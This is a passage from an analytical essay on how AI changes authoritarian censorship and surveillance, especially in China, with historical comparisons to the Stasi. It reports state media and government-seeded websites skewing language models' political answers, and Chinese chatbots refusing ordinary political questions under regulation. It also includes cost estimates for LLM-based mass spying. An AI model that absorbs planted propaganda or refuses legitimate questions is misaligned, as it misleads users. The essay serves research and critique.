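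The repair would be partial. Farrell points out that the uncensored conversation outside China differs from the one Chinese citizens would have if nobody censored them. Someone in Toronto may criticise the Communist Party at length and never mention the factory closure that has people in Henan furious. Law adds that coded expressions on Weibo and WeChat may not resemble anything on Western platforms. Law also thinks that foreigners paid by a government to write examples of dissent would often lack the cultural knowledge to get the slang right.

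Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that the government cannot collect their coded language and train its software on it. This would protect the codes but still leave the censors with useful material, because plain criticism is probably a good part of what made the Twitter posts useful to Yang's classifier.

A reader commenting on a post by Farrell recalled an old joke about the Soviet Union, in which the Soviets plan to keep Finland capitalist after communism has conquered the world, to find out what things should cost. Yang's result puts a censor in a similar position, but he has an advantage over the planners in the joke because he can collect posts from a foreign website without anyone's help.

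### Models that have read the world's text

Yang's result concerns censorship software that learns from domestic posts. Face recognition seems unlikely to suffer in the same way, though Truex wondered whether it might, because China has too few dissidents to train it on. Software can learn to match faces from pictures of anyone, so it doesn't need pictures of dissidents. The problem would affect software meant to predict who will become a dissident, because that requires past examples of dissidents.

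A large language model is a harder case for the theory. Its makers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text from many countries, then train it to follow written instructions. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) describes how the Chinese government already uses such models to automate censorship. But pretraining alone does not remove the need for domestic labels. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) combines the pretrained model BERT with a simple classifier. Pretraining gives BERT a general model of the language, but the classifier still needs labeled examples to learn what Chinese censors remove.

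A model that follows instructions may not need labelled examples. The morning after the parade, an official could have told it to flag any joke about how long the leader will live, without waiting for people to make a thousand such jokes and for reviewers to label them. The model has to understand the jokes to apply this rule, but it could have learned to do so from billions of other sentences, many of them written by people with nothing to fear.

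A first-rate human analyst who had read nothing but Weibo all her life would still recognise a call to gather outside the town hall as a threat the first time she saw one. If software could do as well, much of what Yang measured was the narrowness of a certain kind of classifier, and repression would spoil a censor's tools much less.

To test this directly, someone would have to give a model posts from a crisis that began after its training ended, along with instructions written before the crisis, and compare its choices with those of experienced human censors. The evidence so far is less direct, because it concerns models' answers to political questions.

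### What state media does to a model

The main study, by Hannah Waight, Yang, Roberts and four co-authors, appeared in *Nature* (reported in Fortune, 2026). *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, describes how they chose 38 countries where at least 70 per cent of the national language's speakers live, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about each country's politics in that language and in English. The less open a country's media, the more often the answers in its own language were more favourable to those in power than the answers in English.

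They then looked for the cause in China. In a typical set of training text drawn from Common Crawl, a vast copy of the public web, state-produced news was 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia. Commercial models could reproduce passages of state-coordinated media, which suggests that their makers had not filtered it out. Finally, the researchers trained a publicly downloadable model on additional state-coordinated documents. The model, which had previously answered in Chinese that China was an autocratic country, now answered that it was a democratic one. They warn that the size of this change should not be taken too literally, because recently added documents have an unusually strong influence on a model.

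Roberts had found signs of the same thing in much simpler software. Programs that process language often turn each word into a row of numbers, which they learn from the company the word keeps. The closeness of two words with rows u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the rows point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. If "election" mostly turns up in sentences about disorder, its row will end up close to that of "disorder". Yang and Roberts compared political words, mainly democratic terms and propaganda, in Chinese-language Wikipedia and in Baidu Baike, its censored Chinese counterpart. As GovAI's *Margaret Roberts & Jeffrey Ding on Censorship’s Implications for Artificial Intelligence* recounts, the associations were very different.

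So repression affects even text drawn from the whole world, especially in languages spoken mostly under one government. Yang notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024) that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China and eight in ten Russian speakers live in Russia. Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, while Chinese-language Wikipedia has 1.3 million.

A model with this bias may still work well as a censor. The same model gives less flattering answers about the government in English, so it has learned the critical view too, and a censor could write instructions in English. Training on a lot of state media might even help by teaching the model the official line. A model that calls China a democracy may easily recognize that a post calling it a dictatorship departs from that line.

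Refusals could be a more practical obstacle. Roberts told Truex that when she used DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents, it would not answer some questions and got some things wrong. A ministry that used such a model to look for forbidden posts might find that the model would not discuss them. According to Fortune, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, found a related pattern in models from four American companies. They were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech as to refuse to criticise those of freer countries.

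However, a model that refuses to write criticism may still recognise it, and its owner can usually change what it refuses. Pan told Truex that part of DeepSeek's censorship happens in the application, outside the model, so a supplier could presumably leave that part out for the police. Restrictions from training would take more work to remove. The difficulty may be as much political as technical, since an official would have to approve a model that can write freely about everything the state forbids.

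Whoever writes the instructions also has to know what to forbid. Nobody writing a list in October 2022 would have included the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up a month later. A broader rule, such as "flag anything people are using as a sign of protest", might have worked if the model could infer the paper's meaning from the surrounding photographs and comments. The model would have to be better at interpreting context, but it would not need honest posts from before the protests.

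### Counting the people who stay silent

A censor has to recognise a dangerous post, but a ruler who wants to measure public opinion has to know how many people agree with it and have written nothing. Uncensored posts from Twitter may show what discontent sounds like in Chinese, but they cannot show how common it is in Henan, and an official cannot supply that number by writing an instruction. Fixing the censor's software would therefore not solve the ruler's older problem of measuring public opinion, unless AI could infer private opinions from something other than public statements.

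The bias that Waight and colleagues found may also do more harm when a model is used to measure opinion than when it is used to censor, because a censor's model can use the official line, but that line is bad evidence of what people think. If a minister asks a model what farmers think of a land reform, and the model learned about farmers largely from state newspapers, he may get his own propaganda back, presented as an independent assessment.

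### Why the cause is political

Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem, because the data are social. People produce them, and governments influence what people dare to produce. A company that lacks pictures of cats can take more, but a ruler who wants more honest posts has to make honesty less dangerous, which also lets his opponents find one another. Repression makes him want a good censorship program, but it also makes the program worse by discouraging the honest posts it needs to learn from.

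Roberts gives institutions similar importance. In their essay, she and Yang describe how censorship and propaganda make data more uniform, and argue that this also affects AI in democracies. Yang's dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, presents evidence that authoritarian politics both enhance and limit AI's usefulness for repression.

Yang's argument is strong for measuring opinion, because the missing information is what people think, and the ruler has given them a reason to hide it, but the argument goes too far for censorship. In his own experiment, taking data from elsewhere at least partly solved the problem. A pretrained model already has much of that benefit, since its makers have collected text from countries where people speak more freely.

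This remedy depends on there being enough free speech to collect. Yang cites a figure from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, that four in five people live in countries that are not fully free. Governments have also begun to publish text for AI models to learn from. Roberts told Truex that Russia had put many websites online so that AI companies would collect them along with everything else. Waight and colleagues had no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models, but they expect attempts in future. Propaganda that a government plants abroad could end up in the text its own censors rely on for honest examples, although the government could exclude its own websites if it kept a list of them.

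## What have language models changed in censorship and opinion monitoring since 2023?

Since 2023, Chinese companies, police forces and universities have been adding language models to a censorship system that already worked without them. Models that follow written instructions could reduce the problems that missing examples cause for censors. It is hard to tell whether they do in practice, because most of the evidence comes from tenders, advertisements, official announcements and leaks. These documents can show what officials want and what they are willing to buy, but few contain measured results, and even a system in daily use may work badly.

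### Censorship before language models

The simplest tool is a list of banned words. Software compares each new post with the list and blocks any match or sends it to a human reviewer. ASPI, an Australian think tank, describes how companies extended such lists to words in pictures and audio transcripts. Lists are fast and cheap, but they don't account for context. A list that contains "Tiananmen" flags a tourist's question about when the square opens but misses a post that says "that square in Beijing".

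Classifiers were an improvement because they could weigh many signs together and estimate how likely each post was to be forbidden. People still reviewed doubtful cases. Roberts told Truex that when she and Pan began studying Chinese censorship, it mostly consisted of many people reading posts. Law points out that by 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users, far too many for manual review alone.

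The business of reporting on public opinion developed alongside censorship. China Media Project (2025) traces it to 2007, when parents looking for their missing children exposed a complex of brick kilns in Shanxi province that held over 400 people in conditions close to slavery. Anger spread online faster than officials could contain it. By 2008, state media, private companies and universities were setting up centres to collect online discussion and warn clients of trouble. In 2013, local governments made up 57 per cent of those clients.

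### What the companies sell

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, sells software that screens text, pictures, audio and live video. The software blocks content, slows its spread or queues it for human review, depending on how likely it is to be forbidden. Baidu says language models help with borderline pictures. A companion product divides the queue into high-risk and ordinary cases, leaves satire and coded speech to reviewers, and uses their decisions to train the model further. Tencent, which owns WeChat, sells a similar service. It assigns users risk scores based on their behaviour and can check nicknames, group chats and internal announcements in workplace software.

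ASPI's account of these products relies heavily on the companies' own descriptions. It shows that working products are on sale but gives no error rates, and the companies have an obvious reason to overstate how well their software works. The sales probably still matter, because Chinese law makes every platform responsible for what its users post, and a small forum that could never have built such a system can now rent one.

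Platforms can also bury a post without deleting it, by ranking it low in search results or showing it to few people. A regulation in force since March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, requires recommendation algorithms to "adhere to mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", which usually means praise for party policies. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, says it ranks videos by relating users' likes, shares and watching time to features of each video. A language model could give the ranking software a better description of what a video says, but the evidence on ranking is mostly rules and company statements, so it is hard to tell what language models have added.

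Summarizing public opinion for officials is a more natural use of language models, which are good at condensing large amounts of text. Eefung, a company in Changsha, sells a tool for analysts who write reports on public opinion, and claims that it makes them more than ten times as efficient. A large time saving is plausible, but the figure comes from an advertisement and concerns how fast analysts write. An official could receive ten times as many reports and still have a poor idea of what people think.

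### The leaked dataset

The best look inside one of these systems came from an unsecured server linked to Baidu, where Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a collection of articles. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that the collection was 300 gigabytes and contained 133,000 pieces of content and instructions for a language model. China Media Project examined a small part of it. Each article came with the same instruction, telling the model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and assign the article to one of 38 categories.

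Three categories had the highest priority: military news, current political affairs, and "social developments", which covered social problems, disputes over people's livelihoods, and emergencies. The description of current political affairs mentioned Taiwan's politics, the only concrete example in all 38 descriptions. The articles dated from roughly February to December 2024 and included advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge, and a story about a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses.

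China Media Project gave Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, the instruction and an article, and it returned a category in a format that other programs can read. So an ordinary commercial model can follow the instruction. Nobody has shown how often it picks the right category, and some articles may not have a single right category, since reports of officials sentenced for corruption turned up under both social developments and political affairs.

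The instruction is to sort articles by subject, which takes much less judgement than censoring them. An article that praises the army and one that mocks it both belong under military news, and a state media bulletin can land in the same category as a wild rumour. A person or another program still has to decide what to do with each article.

Even so, the instruction has a model do labelling that people used to do by hand. China Media Project cites a Chinese state television estimate that machines now do about 60 per cent of data labelling, though that figure covers the whole labelling industry, not only censorship.

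China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu made the dataset or that regulators chose the categories. The leak therefore shows part of an opinion-monitoring service that is in use or close to it, but whose owner and customers are unknown.

### Police and prosecutors

In February 2025 the city of Hangzhou announced that it had added the language model DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", a system that pools data from cameras and public services. Many local police forces made similar announcements that year, mentioning uses in predicting risks, dispatching officers and analysing data. Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle characteristics. The prison administration of Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of criminals from their communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments.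 It hoped to use the graph to make predictions.

ASPI, which collected these announcements, warns that agencies and their suppliers have a motive to exaggerate because adopting AI is national policy. A police force that only used a chatbot to help officers write reports could have issued a similar press release. The announcements are good evidence that many forces wanted to be seen using DeepSeek, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek changed whom they watched or arrested.

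Prosecutors in Shanghai began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. A prosecutor has to explain why and complete an approval form if he wants to drop a case that the model recommends prosecuting, or wants probation for someone for whom the model recommends prison. A human still decides, but agreeing with the model takes less work than disagreeing.

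One of the few numbers comes from Anhui province, where an AI system launched in April 2025 reportedly cut the time prosecutors needed to review a case by 50 to 70 per cent. The system handles thefts, assaults, traffic accidents and dangerous driving, which are common offences with many past cases to learn from, so the saving may not carry over to political cases. Without a comparison of the decisions, we also cannot tell whether prosecutors read the files faster or read less of them.

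### Firewalls for export

In September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of documents and source code leaked from Geedge Networks and a partner laboratory. Both helped build the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites in China. Lantern, a project that draws technical lessons from the leak, lists Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan as buyers of Geedge's main product.

InterSecLab, a research group, analysed the leak in a 76-page report. According to Law, it found that the software looks for unusual patterns in network traffic, scores users' behaviour and flags some users as suspicious. Human analysts then review the alerts, adjust the software's sensitivity and decide what to do. This is a kind of AI, but it appears to have little to do with language models. Unusual traffic can reveal that someone is using a tool to get round the firewall, even if no program understands what she reads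 or writes. The leak is good evidence that the buyers' systems still depend on people, but we can learn little from it about what language models have changed.

Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that, according to leaked documents, Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar, had installed Geedge's equipment in its data centres. The equipment could track people online and block websites. Frontiir denied helping with censorship or surveillance. Ablove, Walker and colleagues describe their *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (2026) as the first code analysis of a core component of a national firewall.

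In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million web domains from the leaked files and compared them with the two lists that censorship researchers use most. Of the domains that turned out to be censored, 298,955, or 93.7 per cent, were on neither list. Outsiders probably know even less about which private messages are censored, because those are harder to check than websites, which anyone with an internet connection in the right country can test.

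Lantern's digest of the InterSecLab report argues that a government can now buy a national firewall that would once have taken years of engineering, and that Geedge's customers also benefit from the laboratory's continuing research. Pan told Truex that this dependence is risky because a supplier can cut its customers off. China could restrict its models to domestic use, and American companies could refuse service. But she noted that Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A government that has downloaded the weights could keep using that version after being cut off, but would not get later ones.

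### Languages with few speakers

Censoring posts in Uyghur requires software that can read Uyghur. A single large language model can handle dozens of languages, but ASPI found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models are poor at China's minority languages. Companies have little to gain from building good models for these languages because there are so few customers. By official figures China has 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans, and not all of them speak or read their group's language.

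The state is therefore paying for them. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, which develops models in these four languages. Its website describes a planned platform that would find and follow topics of discussion, judge the feelings people express and warn officials early. The laboratory also intends to use it on countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes. In September 2025 the Tibetan branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, invited bids to move a Tibetan language model onto Huawei's servers. At least one such model evidently exists, but the tender does not establish that anyone uses it to monitor people.

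Companies still advertise for reviewers who can read Tibetan and Uyghur. The government has reduced or abolished teaching in several minority languages, which may make its own monitoring harder. People will presumably write less in those languages, leaving less text to train models on.

### Why Chinese chatbots refuse

Language models also gave censors something new to control, because a chatbot can write forbidden sentences itself. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require such services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator before offering the service to the public. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that companies have to remove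 politically sensitive text from training data and also filter the model's output.

The Measures are rather abstract, as Bit Wise observes in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. A national standard issued in 2025 sets numerical limits. A company may not train on any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or undesirable. It must check at least 4,000 items from each body of training text by hand, and at least 96 per cent of them must be acceptable. The company then tests the model with questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and fewer than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

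Without the limit on unnecessary refusals, the safest chatbot would be one that never discussed China. The government evidently wants useful products too, but it still considers a lot of questions unsafe. Examples from a test set published with an earlier version of the standard include how to plan a peaceful demonstration and how citizens can criticise government policy without breaking the law.

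Engineers who spoke anonymously to Initium Media, a Chinese-language news outlet, compared censoring chatbots to Whac-a-Mole. When someone asked Baidu's Ernie Bot to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, it immediately ended the conversation. People have long used Winnie-the-Pooh to mock Xi Jinping, and Baidu's trainers had apparently anticipated that users might describe the character without naming him.

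### Pan and Xu's comparison

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), measured how differently Chinese and foreign models answer political questions. They wrote 145 questions about people, events and organisations that the Chinese government had censored or that human rights groups had reported on. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models in Chinese, and to all but one of the models in English as well. They asked each model every question a hundred times, in separate conversations and in random order. Most of the models dated from 2023, while DeepSeek and GPT-4o represented 2025.

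BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models refused most often when asked about democracy movements, ethnic conflict and protests, and rarely when asked about leaders and official policies.

Some of the answers they did give were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. BaiChuan's rate was about 8 per cent, but it refused most questions and so had fewer chances to be wrong.

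Pan and Xu also found that the Chinese models gave shorter answers, though this is weaker evidence of censorship. When they removed refusals in their supplement, DeepSeek's answers were about as long as GPT-4's, and much of the remaining difference came from GPT-4o, which gives long answers about everything.

The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the refusals came from training on censored Chinese text instead of from the rules, the difference between languages should have been large. Chinese and American models behaved more alike on 30 less sensitive questions, such as ones about the law on domestic violence, so a general lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for the refusals. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one of them released before the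 Measures took effect.

Pan and Xu stress that none of this proves the rules caused the refusals, since they could not observe the same company with and without the rules. A single early model is also weak evidence about timing. But the regulator has reported forcing changes. After a 2025 campaign, for example, it announced that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources. The rules are the most likely explanation of the refusals, while censored training text may account for more of the false answers.

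ASPI's experiment supports the view that companies build censorship into the models themselves. ASPI asked Chinese and American models to explain 200 images, including photographs of the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong demonstrations. The Chinese models refused more often through providers based in Singapore than through American ones, but they refused through American providers too, so filters on Chinese servers cannot be the whole explanation.

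Better models have not become more candid. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* found that DeepSeek's May 2025 update, which reviewers praised for its skill, was less forthcoming about the South China Sea than the version released four months earlier. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that in July 2025, when hundreds of children had lead poisoning from contaminated food, DeepSeek answered questions about who was responsible by praising the government's response. A more capable model can follow the party's line more smoothly, and may need to refuse fewer questions outright.

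### The people who still read posts

Chinese employers still hire human reviewers. ASPI examined about 100 job advertisements for them from 2025. Most required little more than a bachelor's degree and basic computer skills, and the usual pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about 420 to 840 dollars. Employers wanted "political acumen" and a sense of which stories might become sensitive, and they expected reviewers to help improve the software by reporting its false alarms, its misses and new slang. Managers earned 10,000 to 20,000 yuan a month and needed to know about databases as well as politics. ASPI also cites the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports internet freedom, which found that more than 3,000 recruitment companies were supplying such staff in 2025.

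ASPI concludes that the software still lacks political judgement, and expects future models to need less human help. If so, the dependence on reviewers is a temporary weakness. But the employers advertising for reviewers may have other reasons to want them. A platform that lets a forbidden post through has to answer to the regulator, and the company may be safer if a person approved the decision. Baidu advertises that its review product logs every decision and the rule behind it, which gives customers a record of compliance. If companies keep reviewers partly to have someone to blame, better models will not make all of them redundant.

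The advertisements also can't show whether the number of reviewers is falling, because a company that had cut its staff from 5,000 to 500 would still need to replace people who left.

### Cost and accuracy

Language models have clearly made some steps cheaper, such as labelling articles, and the products on sale cover pictures, audio and live video as well as text. It is much less clear that they have made control cheaper overall, since a government that spends less on reading each post may choose to read more posts. Law cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. That figure covers public security in general and predates today's language models. Law considers it an open question whether AI has reduced the total.

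Outsiders also don't know how accurate the censorship is. Researchers could write a set of messages, some forbidden and some harmless, send them through Chinese accounts and record which ones disappeared. They could repeat this with each new generation of software to see whether misses and wrongful deletions were becoming rarer. But Chinese platforms require users to register under their real names, so the account holders would risk arrest. The platforms could run the same test without risk, and some probably do, but they have no reason to publish the results.

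## Were surveillance states short of analysts or short of good data?

AI that reads as well as an intelligence analyst would help a ruler most if his security service collected more than it could read. If the material was mostly false or irrelevant, extra analysts would add little. The benefit depends on whether AI relieves the binding constraint, the shortage that limits the service's output.

If police states were short of analysts, their files should contain warnings that nobody read in time, and an AI that can read them all at very little cost would find those warnings. If they were short of good data, even services with plenty of staff should have misjudged the public, and an AI would only read the same flattering reports faster. The service may also have understood the situation and told the ruler, who could not or would not act, in which case neither better analysis nor better data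 would have saved him.

### Collecting and understanding

The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that analysts were in short supply. His essay *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective who surveils someone reports where she went, whom she talked to and what she bought, while one who spies on her bugs her home and reports what she said. Phones and payment cards made it practical to surveil everyone, but spying still took too much labor to do on that scale because a person had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them.

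Schneier expects language models to remove this limit. A model can reduce an hour-long meeting to a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. The police could also search old recordings to learn, for instance, whether anyone told a suspect to do what he did. They could map an organisation by looking for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then for everyone those people passed the instructions to.

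Schneier repeated the argument almost unchanged in *AI and Spying*, a law journal article dated 2025. Margaret Roberts said something similar to Truex, that before AI governments struggled to recruit, train and monitor enough people to do the watching. The account is plausible, but neither of Schneier's versions gives a figure for how much material agencies recorded and never listened to.

Schneier also observes that people who know they are being watched conform and censor themselves. He counts this as a harm, but it also weakens his claim that a spy could know "everything about what everybody is talking about", because recordings will contain less as more people come to believe that a machine is listening.

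### The price of reading everything

Suppose ten million people each write and speak 10,000 words a day, or 100 billion words in total. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the state would need about 830,000 full-time readers, one for every twelve people.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English has roughly 1.3 tokens per word. The daily cost in dollars is

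N × w × t × p / 1,000,000,

where N is the number of people, w the words each of them produces, t the tokens per word and p the price of a million tokens. The 100 billion words make about 130 billion tokens. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so the table uses three illustrative ones and adds a country of China's size for comparison.

| Price per million tokens | Daily cost, 10 million people | Daily cost, 1.4 billion people |
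|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $13,000 | $1.8 million |
| $1 | $130,000 | $18 million |
| $10 | $1.3 million | $180 million |

At the wages ASPI found for Chinese censors, about 420 to 840 dollars a month, 830,000 human readers would cost roughly 12 to 23 million dollars a day. Even at the highest price in the table, the model costs about a ninth of the lower daily total.

These sums leave out any text the model writes. A hundred-word note on each person every day would add only 1 per cent to the text, though companies usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. The sums also leave out memory, which could cost much more. An analyst who has followed someone for a month will recognise a reference to last week's quarrel, but a model may have to reread the whole month to do so. Doing this every day for everyone would multiply the cost by about thirty.

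Most of the 10,000 words would also be speech. The state would need a microphone near each speaker, software that could transcribe dialects in a noisy kitchen, and a way into encrypted messages. The calculation assumes that the state has already solved these data-access problems. It also leaves out the work that follows the reading. If the model picks out one person in a thousand, the police have 10,000 more names to deal with each day.

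### A secret police with plenty of staff

East Germany is a good test of whether surveillance states were short of analysts, because its secret police, the Stasi, had so many people. It employed 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6 per cent of the population, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). The BStU, the German agency that kept the Stasi's files after reunification, puts the number of informers at 189,000, about one for every 85 East Germans. CNAS's *The Digital Dictators* (2020) mentions accounts that put the number between 500,000 and two million, and attributes the Stasi's reach to sheer manpower.

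Even the Stasi could not read everything. According to a news report cited by Popplewell (1992) in *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989*, people in Erfurt posted about 90,000 items a day, and the Stasi opened 3,000 of them. More analysts in Berlin would not have found a warning in the other 87,000, because nobody had opened them. Software can copy emails without anyone opening each one by hand, so this limit has largely disappeared wherever the state can access people's messages.

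Popplewell also quotes a former member of the Stasi's central analysis group, who said that district offices compiled ordinary informers' reports, provincial offices condensed them again, and headquarters no longer received the original information. Some condensing was unavoidable because nobody in Berlin could have read it all. An AI at headquarters could read the originals, but that would not help with anything local officials had left out for reasons of their own.

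The Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv, which holds the Stasi's surviving files, has about 887 million sheets of paper. If a sheet holds 250 words, a model at ten cents per million tokens could read them all for about 29,000 dollars. Someone in the Stasi had presumably seen most of these pages when they were filed, but nobody could compare them all and notice, say, that a man in a Rostock file also appeared under another name in Dresden. A model would not find such links by reading each page once. It would have to keep notes and check them against each other, which would cost more, but no human staff could have done this at any price.

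However, the Stasi did not want to know everything. *Vom Scheitern der kybernetischen Utopie* ("On the failure of the cybernetic utopia", 2021) is the historian Christian Booß's study of how the Stasi handled information. According to a summary by the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, the Stasi paid more attention to the state, the economy and military defence than to the opposition, and had worked since the 1960s to collect information more selectively. So some of what it left unread was material it had decided it did not need.

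### What the Stasi reported in 1989

The revolution of 1989 mostly did not surprise the Stasi, judging by the secret reports to the leadership collected by Münkel (2024) in *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*. It should have, if the Stasi had been limited mainly by a shortage of analysts. The Stasi had informers in every opposition group and often tapped the leaders' telephones, so it knew who met where and what they planned. In May it correctly described the opposition as still fairly small. On 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall opened, the new party leader Egon Krenz could read that the old leadership had lost the people's trust for good, and that even senior officials were demanding the truth about the economy.

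Münkel concludes that poor information from the secret police did not cause the leadership's failure to respond. Her figures suggest that reports were held up near the top. The Stasi's analysts wrote 239 domestic reports that year, and Krenz's predecessor, Erich Honecker, received 50 of them before his fall in October. His handwritten notes show that he looked at them but not whether he took them seriously. On 10 October the head of the analysis group held back a long report on the mass demonstrations that was meant for members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee.

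The Politburo's minutes record a direct reference to the Stasi's reports at only one meeting in 1989. This is weak evidence that the Politburo neglected the reports, because members often discussed the events they covered without citing them, and the head of the Stasi, Erich Mielke, briefed Honecker in private.

Popplewell argues the opposite, that the Stasi failed to predict the revolution adequately and gave the party a distorted picture of society, which encouraged the party's opposition to reform. The Stasi shared the party's ideology, and even during the revolution it believed that presenting party policies more vigorously would end the discontent.

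The two accounts are closer than their conclusions suggest. Münkel also finds reports that blame the unrest on Western infiltration and media, alongside sober ones that list empty shops, travel restrictions and the party's own failures. The Stasi seems to have been good at establishing who was doing what, but reluctant to admit why. Münkel has better evidence on how much the leadership knew, since she has edited the reports from the whole year, while Popplewell wrote soon after the events and relied heavily on an early selection. The errors about the causes of the unrest came from ideology, and a language model trained to follow the party line could repeat them however well it understood what it read.

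Even with tens of thousands of officers, the Stasi's files could not show whether people would revolt before those people had made up their minds. This gap had little to do with ideology, and Kuran's account of Iran describes a similar one. On 31 August 1989, Mielke met the heads of his regional offices and asked one of them whether "17 June" would break out tomorrow, meaning a repeat of the 1953 uprising (Stasi Mediathek, *Dienstbesprechung zwischen Mielke und den Chefs der Bezirksverwaltungen*).

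### Knowing and being unable to act

The political scientist Martin Dimitrov found much the same in other communist archives. He told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023) that in the 1980s the Bulgarian government knew in extraordinary detail how unpopular it was. He argues that to use such knowledge, a government needs enough economic growth to pay for concessions and enough public fear that arresting a few people will deter the rest. By then Bulgaria had neither. Dimitrov therefore attributes the regimes' collapse in 1989 to their inability to act on the information they had.

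Some of this information was good because people had volunteered it. Citizens wrote to the authorities to ask for housing, jobs, or unpaid wages, and they had no reason to hide what they lacked. Dimitrov considers such complaints more reliable than surveillance, because people who suspect they are being watched may feign loyalty. Complaints also have gaps, since complaining about politics is dangerous. But they show that a repressive state can get honest data if it offers something in return and doesn't punish people for asking.

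An AI could read every complaint and group them by town and subject, work that would otherwise take many clerks. But officials could see the most important sign in Dimitrov's archives just by counting the letters. The number of complaints fell as the regimes approached collapse, and officials understood this to mean that people no longer trusted the government to help.

Other material was of little use even to careful readers. Several services collected jokes about the regime, and one Bulgarian report covered people's dreams. Officials did not know what to do with any of this, because someone who jokes about the leader may just want to be funny.

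Good reports can also help the ruler's rivals. Matovski (2024) notes in the book review *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information* that the Bulgarian leader Todor Zhivkov knew about both the public's discontent and a plot against him in the Politburo. The plotters found the courage to move only after they had read the security services' reports on the discontent. Similarly, in East Berlin on 16 October, the day before Krenz and his allies overthrew Honecker, Mielke sent Krenz a report on the worsening public mood (Stasi Mediathek, *Schreiben Mielkes an Krenz mit Information zu Reaktionen der Bevölkerung*).

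These cases are persuasive about 1989, but they come from regimes that fell and whose archives then opened. They do not show that information is useless to a government that still has money and citizens who fear it. Dimitrov chose China for comparison because its regime survived 1989. According to Matovski, it survived with a less sophisticated police state than those in Eastern Europe because ruling a mainly rural society was simpler.

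### China's five-person teams

China has far better technology than the Stasi had, but its surveillance still relies on many people. Minxin Pei, author of *The Sentinel State* (2024), estimated their numbers from Chinese county yearbooks. The domestic security police probably have about 100,000 agents, while a force as large as the Stasi relative to population would have 8.4 million. The party compensates by giving surveillance tasks to universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that there are 9.8 to 15.4 million ordinary informants, most of them unpaid, and calls labour and organisation the backbone of the system.

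Pei calls his figure for informants a rough estimate. He also says that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works, because the details are secret. Software may therefore do more of the surveillance than county yearbooks show.

But much of the work Pei describes is watching people rather than reading. Between 7.3 and 12.7 million people are on two large watch lists, and local officials and informants have to check where they are. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the yearly session of the National People's Congress, the authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Giving everyone on the lists a team that size would take 36 to 64 million watchers. Pei thinks an economic slump could overwhelm the system if it drove another 1 per cent of the population into protest. Better reading would not provide the extra watchers, and it might worsen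 the shortage by producing names faster than the police could deal with them.

Dimitrov gives a different reason for China's use of informants. Cameras and message monitoring often leave it unclear whether someone has subversive intentions, so the government needs people to interpret what the machines collect. This is an analyst's work, and a more capable AI could presumably do some of it, but not all, because a neighbour may know about a grudge or a sick child that nobody has written down. It also would not fill the blind spots Pei mentions, such as targets who wear masks or leave their phones at home.

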